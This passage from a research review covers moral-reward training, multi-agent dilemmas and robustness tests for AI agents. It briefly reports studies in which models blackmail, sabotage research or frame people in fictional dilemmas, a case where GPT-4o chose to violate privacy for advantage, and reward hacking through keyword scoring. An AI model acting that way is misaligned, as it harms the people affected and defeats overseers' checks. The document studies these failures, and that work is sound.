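where π₀ is the original policy, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the original policy as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose the model originally cooperates 20% of the time, cooperating earns 3 points more than defecting, and λ = 1. The odds of cooperating rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e³, or about 5, so the model now cooperates 83% of the time. If both actions earn the same, the odds don't change. Pretraining therefore has most influence where the moral reward gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

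### What models do without a moral reward

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, measured these tendencies in nine models that were available in early 2025. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player puts part of its money into a pool that grows and is then split equally. Each game had a neutral version and three moral ones:

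- business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully;
- rival AI companies can violate their users' privacy to gain an advantage;
- rival manufacturers can save money by harming the environment.

The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. In some runs the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The models received no explicit goal, but in one privacy game GPT-4o reasoned that violating privacy "could be strategically advantageous", and then did so.

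The table shows five of the nine models. Half of the opponents always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that ignored its opponent would match the opponent's last move 50% of the time. We can use the actual match rate to estimate how often a model cooperated with each kind of opponent. These estimates, shown in the last two columns, are approximate because the match rate leaves out the first round.

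| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Match with opponent's last move, moral | With a cooperator (estimate) | With a defector (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 53% | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% | 76% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% | 82% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% | 14% | 2% |

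All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, by between 8 and 48 percentage points, so the moral wording affected them even though selfish choices were still rewarded. None was consistently moral. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to reciprocating, while GPT-4o-mini treated cooperators and defectors almost alike. Cooperating hurt GPT-4o-mini in rounds where a bad choice could end the game. It stayed above the threshold 86% of the time in the neutral versions but only 52% in the moral ones.

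Reciprocity isn't always the better norm in these games. A company that violates its users' privacy because a rival did so harms people who have done nothing wrong. Retaliation is easier to justify against a partner who has broken a contract, because the agent owed truthful reporting to that partner.

A model's tendencies also depend on how researchers present the game. GPT-4o cooperated only 20% of the time in the neutral versions here, but *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cooperated too much and responded too little to incentives when given instructions modelled on those economists give to human subjects. A designer therefore can't measure a model's moral prior in one game and assume that it holds in another.

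### Training on moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied their earlier moral rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. At each step the model received a prompt with a payoff table and both players' last moves, and had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). Any other answer received a 6-point penalty. The prompt never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma or cooperation, so that the model would not repeat what it had learned about the game from its training text.

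Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player 0. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the game's points, on the sum of both players' points (utilitarian), on a penalty of 3 for defecting against a co-player that had just cooperated (deontological), and on the points combined with that penalty. For each reward, we can calculate how much more the agent gets in one round by cooperating than by defecting. The difference is the same whatever the co-player does in that round:

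| Reward | Gain from cooperating after the co-player cooperated | Gain from cooperating after the co-player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Points | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | 2 | 2 |
| Deontological | 3 | 0 |
| Points and penalty | 2 | −1 |

The researchers trained the model against tit-for-tat for 1,000 episodes of five rounds each, and repeated the training five times. The results fit the table well. When its only reward was the game's points, the model learned to defect, although steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned it 3 points per round instead of 1. It apparently learned from each round's reward without considering later rounds. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate.

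The combined reward, which adds a moral penalty to a selfish reward, makes tit-for-tat the best policy in each single round. If two tit-for-tat players start from random previous moves, they cooperate permanently, defect permanently or alternate, and on average they cooperate half the time. The model trained on this reward also cooperated about half the time. It followed the norm of not defecting against a cooperator, but often remained stuck in mutual defection.

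In the tabular experiments, agents with the deontological reward kept cooperating with defectors, although the reward favours neither action after a defection. But when the researchers later tested the language models against a random opponent, the models mostly defected after a defection, something like tit-for-tat players. Pretraining may have taught them to answer defection with defection, the half of the norm that the reward leaves out. The prompt probably contributed too, because its instruction was to choose the action that would achieve the highest score.

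That wording also creates a problem for the other moral rewards. A model that learns to cooperate when asked for the highest score is learning to disregard part of its instructions. A designer would want it to do this only for moral reasons, but a reward attached to a single word gives the model little basis for distinguishing those reasons from others.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether training on a moral reward could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. They trained models on the game's points for 500 episodes and then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. By the end, these models cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward throughout, but in later tests the two groups behaved similarly. The method also worked when two language models trained against each other, though with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

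### Computed answers and rewarded reasons

Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only after the model has tried it, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate, if someone can work them out. Lu and colleagues did this for GPT-4o by calculating the best strategies for two kinds of player in three economic games. They then trained a version of the model on each set of strategies and the reasoning behind it. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In another, one player decides whether to trust the other with an investment. In the third, one player proposes a split of money that the other can reject.

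The first kind of player, *homo economicus*, maximises its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull write its utility as

u = (1 − κ) P(x, y) + κ P(x, x)

where P(x, y) is the player's own payoff when it plays x and the other plays y, and κ is the weight of the moral term. With the payoffs used by Tennant and colleagues, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting 1. The player cooperates in both cases if κ is above 1/3.

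The moral term uses only the player's own payoffs, unlike the utilitarian reward. Like swapping places with another player, it works best when the players are alike. In all three games, the fine-tuned models followed their intended preferences more consistently than the original GPT-4o.

Most moral dilemmas have no payoff table from which to calculate an answer. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) therefore had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through 680 written dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and recorded which of two actions each theory favoured. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Utilitarianism favoured killing the enemy, while deontology and virtue ethics favoured refusing.

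The theories disagreed on 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and 50 others to test it. They trained a separate copy for each theory with these rewards:

- 3 for choosing the action that the theory favours;
- −1 for choosing the other action;
- −3 if the choice is unclear;
- 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning, up to a total of 2.

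At each step the model writes four answers to the same dilemma, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before keywords are counted, the favoured choice scores 3 and any other choice scores −1. If one answer makes the favoured choice and three do not, the average is 0, so the favoured choice becomes more likely. Keywords add at most 2 points, so an answer that makes the wrong choice can't score above 1. Once all four answers make the favoured choice, their scores differ only by keywords, and training makes the model more likely to use the theory's vocabulary, whether or not its reasoning improves.

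On the test dilemmas, the alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. Training on virtue ethics never raised the score above its initial 0.586.

An and Du calculate these scores by measuring how often the model agrees with each theory and passing the three rates through a softmax function. This can magnify the differences, so the scores are not agreement rates. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with utilitarianism in 80% of dilemmas and with each of the other two theories in 45% would score 0.94 for utilitarianism. They also report the best score on the test dilemmas from any point in training, which probably overstates the results. The deontological model peaked halfway through its 150 training steps and then got worse.

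An and Du suggest that virtue training failed because the original model already leaned towards virtue ethics. This explanation seems incomplete, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Virtue ethics is also an awkward fit for this kind of reward because it concerns what sort of person one should be, and a choice between two actions may reveal little about that.

It is unclear whether rewarding moral reasoning improves a model's choices. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three larger models on the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a deontological reward for actions or a reward for moral reasoning, which another language model scored. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the two rewards led to almost the same results on two ethics tests outside the game.

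### From one game to another

It matters more to a designer whether a norm that a model learns in a small game affects what it does elsewhere. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other two-player games, including the Stag Hunt, with new labels "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. The deontological models almost never defected against a cooperator in any of these games.

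This norm should transfer easily because an agent can follow it without considering the payoffs. Always copying the co-player's last move, for example, satisfies it in every game. The utilitarian norm is harder because the best action changes with the payoffs, and the models did worse on it. They cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where the highest total payoff required defection. They had trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always maximised the total, so training never rewarded them for distinguishing the two.

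The models had also learned to respond to the labels themselves. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed. In the tests with new labels, cooperation still had the lower number, so a model that had only learned to choose the lower number could appear to have transferred a utilitarian norm. The models also tended to follow their trained pattern in unrelated prompts that used the original labels but had no payoffs. Training on several games with randomly assigned labels would be a simple way to discourage such habits.

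Lu and colleagues tested their two fine-tuned models on situations less like the training games, including the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must put either its passengers or other people at risk. Both models preferred the car that saves more lives. The self-interested model became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be the passengers, while the moral model did not change its answer. This difference is what one would expect from the two models' preferences.

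In the other test, two companies repeatedly set prices. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly as much as a monopoly would. The self-interested model charged less and the moral model charged the least, but all three charged more than the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium). When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested model charged the competitive price and the moral model charged well below it.

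The moral model's low prices are good for customers, but its training should have produced higher ones. If P is profit, a *homo moralis* company considers what would happen if both companies charged the same price, and finds that a high price earns more. The formula therefore predicts prices above the competitive level, whatever the prompt emphasises. The model may have combined its training with ideas from pretraining about how a decent company treats its customers. The resulting prices were arguably better than those the formula predicts, but a designer could not have used the formula to foresee them.

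Singh tested whether training in the Prisoner's Dilemma carries over to ethics more generally. One test asked 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong from a benchmark called ETHICS. The other had 30 scenarios with four possible actions each, scored for harm, deception and similar faults, so a lower score is better. Each cell below gives the accuracy on ETHICS and then the scenario score:

| Model | No training | Game points only | Points and reward for moral actions |
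|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 78.0%, 0.048 | 77.5%, 0.046 | 66.5%, 0.035 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 81.0%, 0.050 | 81.0%, 0.083 | 83.0%, 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.5%, 0.086 | 63.5%, 0.069 | 63.0%, 0.065 |

After moral training, the largest model chose slightly better actions but became clearly worse at judging right and wrong. Singh checked that its answers were still readable, so the drop reflects changed judgements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on the game's points alone improved the scenario score almost as much as training with the moral reward added. Small differences like these are weak evidence with only 30 scenarios, but the table gives little reason to expect broad moral improvement from this game.

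### Whether trained values transfer more widely

A simple game with one-word answers may be an unusually poor way to teach values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several richer kinds of training on models from the AI company Anthropic. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

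Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the model behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. However, training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

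In another dataset, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. The model took no actions in these conversations, yet training on them also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text. This model also did better in the broader audit. The improvement depended largely on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much better than before training.

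Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. In related work, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic researchers report that teaching models the contents of a written specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

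These results suggest that a designer should train a model on the reasons for a norm in many situations, and not only reward the right move in one. But Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work. They mostly studied small and mid-sized Claude models, and they don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking when a model's training encourages it. Because their main tests involve dilemmas such as blackmail, the tests don't show whether a model would keep cooperating with a partner that could retaliate or take advantage of it.

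Training against a specific fault can sometimes transfer as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One difference may be that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one test.

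Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of *Teaching Claude Why*, which appeared seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that transferred by trying many variants and checking each against tests unlike the training data, but several variants did not transfer.

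## Testing whether the norm holds

An agent that behaves well at the end of training has done so with particular co-players, payoffs and random seeds. An evaluator can change these one at a time and see how the agent's behavior changes, if at all.

| Test | What it detects | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Train again with new random seeds | Settings that suit only the seeds used to choose them | The average falls, or some runs collapse |
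| Replace the moral term with one that ignores other agents | Gains that come only from a change in the size of the reward | The control does as well as the moral agent |
| Play with copies, selfish agents and strangers | Conduct that depends on familiar partners | Selfish players exploit the agent, or it punishes harmless strangers |
| Let selfish learners join later | Weaknesses that take time to find | The newcomers learn to live off the agent, or the group stops cooperating |
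| Switch the moral term off and keep training | Conduct that lasts only while it earns a moral reward | The agent becomes selfish |
| Rescale the payoffs, then change the game | Moral terms of a fixed size, and fixed habits | Conduct changes when only the scale does, or stays the same when the norm requires something else |
| Enlarge the group | Concern that averaging dilutes | The agent does harm in a large group that it would not do in a pair |
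| Restrict what agents see | Reliance on information the agent will not have | Cooperation collapses, or the agent blames the wrong player |

### New seeds and a control

A seed sets the random numbers in a training run, and runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents 20 simple games in which players both cooperate and compete. In one game about a platform and its developers, the average returns of four algorithms were 59–93% lower in a ten-seed extension of the study than with the first seven seeds. Runs seemed to end with returns either around 3,000 or above 40,000, and a statistical test confirmed this split for two of the algorithms. An average describes neither outcome, so it is better to report every run.

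If one run in three collapses, a test with three seeds will miss the problem 30% of the time, and a test with eight will miss it 4% of the time. The seeds also have to be different from those used to choose the settings, because a designer who tries many settings and keeps the best will partly have selected lucky runs.

The control is necessary because adding a moral term usually changes the size of the reward as well as its meaning. Coopetition-Gym lets a tester run the same game with three kinds of reward: the agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted sum of the others' payoffs, or the average payoff. In a game based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86. If both earn 10, Sony's reward is 10 under the first scheme and 18.6 under the second. An agent that does better with the second reward may be responding to its partner's payoff,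 or it may learn faster from larger numbers. Training the agent on its own payoff multiplied by 1.86 would show which explanation is correct.

A stricter control adds another agent's rewards from a different episode. The extra term then varies as much as the real one, but the agent's actions can't affect it. Such controls can change the conclusion. In Harvest, agents that only rescaled their own rewards had a higher Nash welfare than the self-referenced benevolent agents of Mohamed and colleagues.

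Pant and Yu also found that shared rewards were not the only cause of failed training. In a game with six agents, training with three algorithms broke down mostly when the agents' rewards depended on one another's payoffs. But in 135 shorter runs, training broke down every time, even when each agent received only its own payoff.

### Strangers and selfish players

Agents that train together adapt to one another's quirks, so good results among them may not carry over to other agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) addresses this problem with more than 250 test scenarios in over 50 games, including Clean Up, Harvest and Coins. Agents can train in a game for as long as the designer likes, but they are tested with players they have never encountered, such as one in Clean Up that cleans only if others do. In visitor mode, the tested agents are a minority and have to fit in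 with the strangers' conventions. In resident mode, they are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present.

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the tested agents. This is the wrong measure for a moral prior, because agents can raise it by exploiting the strangers they play with. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the strangers' average return and how equally they share it. A tester can compare both measures with their values when selfish agents replace the tested ones.

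The scores can mislead. Melting Pot rescales them so that an agent acting at random usually gets about 0 and a selfish agent trained on that scenario gets about 1. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every algorithm scored well, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random agent's reward were −100 and the selfish agent's were 10, an agent with a reward of 0 would score 100/110, or about 0.91.

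Coopetition-Gym has simpler games, for which it can calculate reference returns for selfish and cooperative play. Its exploitation audit makes all players follow fixed actions, so it tests the game and not the trained agent, but a tester could still run the audit's list of deviations against the agent. Abrupt late defection never benefited the defector at the others' expense in 504 tests. Gradually reducing cooperation over the last fifth of a game did so in six of the 20 games, but the gain was at most 0.41%. An agent that tolerates small losses before it punishes might be open to the same gradual exploitation.

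Another useful test comes from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a paper about teamwork rather than morality. It swaps the partner's policy halfway through an episode to see whether the agent adapts. To test an agent built to reciprocate, one could replace a defector with a visibly different player that cooperates. If the agent keeps retaliating, it is punishing the new player for what the defector did.

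### When agents choose their partners

Most experiments assign partners, but outside the laboratory agents may choose whom they deal with. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied this choice in populations of mixed moral types. They used the selfish learner and four moral types from their earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, and added an antisocial opposite for each moral type:

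| Type | Reward | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | Mostly defected |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points | Slowly learned to cooperate |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player that cooperated last time | Cooperated almost always from early on |
| Equality | Higher for more equal points | Varied with the population |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | Often defected at first, then cooperated almost always |
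| Anti-utilitarian | Minus both players' points | Quickly learned to defect |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a player that cooperated last time | Did not always defect |
| Inequality | Higher for more unequal points | Varied with the population |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting | Often cooperated at first, then defected |

There were nine populations, one for each agent type. Each had 16 agents, with eight of that type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round with it. Two cooperators each got a reward of 3 and two defectors each got 1. If only one agent defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. Each agent used one deep Q-network to choose partners and another to play. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

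Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, reaching about 70% by the end, and those with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated least. Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more points than moral ones, probably by exploiting them. Deontological agents earned the fewest.

The deontological agents did badly because of the partners they chose. Where they were the majority, they cooperated almost always, yet the population as a whole cooperated only 60% of the time. They preferred anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent penalised only for defecting against cooperators is safest with a defector. This holds even for an agent that has learned always to cooperate, because 5% of moves in the experiment were random and half of those were defections. Picking a cooperator therefore brings an average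 penalty of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125, while picking a defector brings none.

These agents earned a high moral reward. A tester who looked only at that reward, or only at assigned pairs, would have missed the problem. Rewarding an agent for cooperating with cooperators, instead of penalising it for defecting against them, would probably remove the incentive to seek out defectors.

The anti-utilitarian agent, by contrast, earned many points in this population because cooperators kept choosing it. Its own reward was lower, though, because defecting against a cooperator gives the pair 4 points in total, while mutual defection gives them only 2. When it could choose, it avoided the deontological agents and picked the aggressive agent.

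Selfish learners mostly defected, and even with a utilitarian majority their cooperation fell to about 10%. With an equality-minded majority, it stayed near 40% for longer. This is probably partly because equality agents gain by matching their partner's move but see only its last one, so copying that move is a reasonable guess. A selfish agent that had just cooperated would then be more likely to meet cooperation. The outcome was still far from equal. With these payoffs, a round scores 1 for equality if the moves match and 0 if they don't, and the average never rose above 0.7, so one player exploited the other in at least 30% of rounds.

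Partner choice did little to penalize selfish agents, which did not become unpopular as partners even where they were the majority. In an earlier study that Tennant and colleagues cite, partner choice led purely selfish agents to cooperate because they all preferred cooperative partners. A mixed population includes types that prefer defectors, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

### Later arrivals and further training

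Melting Pot's strangers do not learn during the test, whereas a selfish learner can search for a weakness in the moral agent. The test for such a weakness is to freeze the moral agent's policy, add a selfish learner and train it until its return stops rising. If the learner exploits the agent, the norm does not protect the agent that follows it. The next step is to let the moral agents keep learning too, and add more selfish learners until cooperation breaks down. The number the group can absorb is more useful to report than a pass or fail.

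Turning off the moral term while training continues shows whether the behavior can last without it. If it can't, the designer may not mind as long as nobody will retrain the agent, but it matters a great deal for a language model that other developers will fine-tune.

Good conduct that persists for a while after the switch is weak evidence that the norm holds, because an agent that almost always cooperates unlearns slowly. For a simple policy with two moves, the policy gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the nearly always cooperative agent initially changes about 25 times more slowly. The test should therefore run much longer than a new selfish learner takes to learn to defect, and it should include some forced exploration.

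### Changing the payoffs

If a tester multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, the dilemma stays the same and so should the agent's conduct. Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE, in which agents exchange reward differences, while rescaling the rewards over 4,000 training epochs in four ways:

- growing steadily to five times their original size;
- shrinking to about 2% of it;
- starting at ten times the original size and rising in steps;
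- swinging between large and almost zero while shrinking overall.

The experiments used pairs of players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of two and four in Coins, and groups of 12 in Harvest, with 20 runs each. Returns are not comparable once rewards have been rescaled, so the experiments measured conduct directly, for example by the share of collected coins that matched the player's own colour. Cooperation under DRIVE lapsed only with the last rescaling schedule, and only briefly, when the rewards came close to zero.

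A rival method in which agents give one another a fixed token of 1 did much worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Altmann and colleagues used, 1 is the smallest token that makes cooperation worthwhile, so it becomes too small when the rewards grow. But cooperation also fell when the rewards shrank and the token was more than large enough, so the token being too small can't be the whole explanation.

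The poor results for inequity aversion are weaker evidence about whether changing rewards works. Altmann and colleagues used the guilt weight of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, it lowers a lone defector's payoff from 0 to −0.15, which is still better than the −1 the defector would get by cooperating. Rescaling the payoffs would change the penalty by the same factor, so the weight would be too low at any scale.

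A fixed moral penalty is more fragile. Tennant and colleagues added a penalty of 3 to their language models' game points. This penalty outweighs the 1 point gained by defecting until points are worth three times as much, which happens halfway through training on the first of the four schedules.

Altmann and colleagues rescaled all agents' rewards in the same way. A tester should also change the rewards of only some agents, a change under which ordinary inequity aversion failed in experiments by Demir and colleagues. Finally, the tester should change the game so that the norm requires different behavior. The utilitarian language models failed this test when they kept cooperating in a game where defection gave the highest total reward.

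### Larger groups and narrower views

Group size matters most when the moral term is an average. Suppose an agent in Coins adds the average reward of its co-players to its own. When it takes another player's coin, it gains 1 and the owner loses 2. With one co-player, its total reward for this is 1 − 2 = −1, so it leaves the coin alone. With three co-players, the total is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, so it steals, although the owner loses as much as before. DRIVE avoids this dilution because its penalty depends only on the most exploited neighbour.

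A tester who restricts what agents see should check their estimates separately from their conduct. In Mohamed and colleagues' partial-view experiment, cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed even though their reward estimates were still accurate. Coopetition-Gym can also hide how strongly an agent's reward depends on each other agent. Pant and Yu left this information visible throughout their study, so they have no results on the effect of hiding it.

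### People as co-players

These tests don't show whether people would accept the agent's conduct. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with reinforcement learning agents. Each agent was either selfish or prosocial (a social value orientation target of 0° or 45°) and either steady or clumsy (half of a clumsy agent's actions were replaced at random).

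In the first of three studies, 101 people played with all four agents and earned ten cents per point. They preferred both prosocial agents, even the clumsy one, to both selfish agents. Of the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, perhaps because it was worse at taking their coins. How warm and competent an agent seemed helped predict people's preferences even after accounting for their scores. In another study, 301 people chose whether to play another round with the same agent or alone, and these impressions predicted their choices better than the score did.

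People may also treat an agent differently from a person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Chatting before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, about as high as with a human partner. But people tended to reciprocate with humans and to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. This did them little harm because the chatbot rarely defected first. An agent more prone to defect could exploit unconditional cooperation, especially if it had learned to cooperate only because its training partners retaliated.

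*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a faster interaction, in which a pedestrian and a driver try to cross the same junction. Each starts with 50 points and loses points for changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. A collision leaves the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

The researchers derived three principles from 3,456 crossings by pairs of people: make the outcome predictable early, let one player claim priority while the other yields, and respect whichever player has the advantage. They gave these principles to a language model and trained a small, fast policy to copy its decisions. With human partners, this policy earned a total score nearly four times that of a policy copied from the same model without the principles, and 43% higher than that of pairs of people. Its human partners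 also scored higher than those paired with any other agent.

Respect for advantage added little when the model responded to recordings of human play. But when copies of the same policy played each other, they scored worse without it, because identical agents need some way to decide which of them yields.

### Norm, habit and power

An agent that follows a norm and one that has only learned a habit behave alike until the situation changes. Yang and colleagues also trained agents to imitate people in the crossing game. The agent that imitated only the most successful crossings did worse than those that had also seen failures, apparently because it had never learned to recover from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents cannot learn the logic behind human coordination by imitation. But their own successful policy also learned by imitation, from a language model that was following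 explicit principles. Its success suggests that agents can learn to act in line with a norm by imitation if the examples are good enough, but it doesn't show whether the policy would follow the norm at a different kind of junction.

Matrix games and most gridworld dilemmas also give all players similar power. An agent may avoid harming its co-player because of its norm or because the co-player could retaliate, and the scores are the same either way. Melting Pot 2.0 allows players to have different roles, so a tester could add a player that cannot punish, leave or warn others. If the agent harms this player more than it harms an equal, its restraint toward equals depends on the threat of retaliation.

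Even then, the test measures only the harms its designer chose to score. In the crossing game, the pedestrian loses more in a collision, and Yang and colleagues count this as part of the driver's advantage. When the two sides started out otherwise equal, the people in their experiment more often let the vehicle cross first. An agent that follows the same norm avoids collisions and scores well, but its score doesn't show whether pedestrians should have to give way because they have more to lose.
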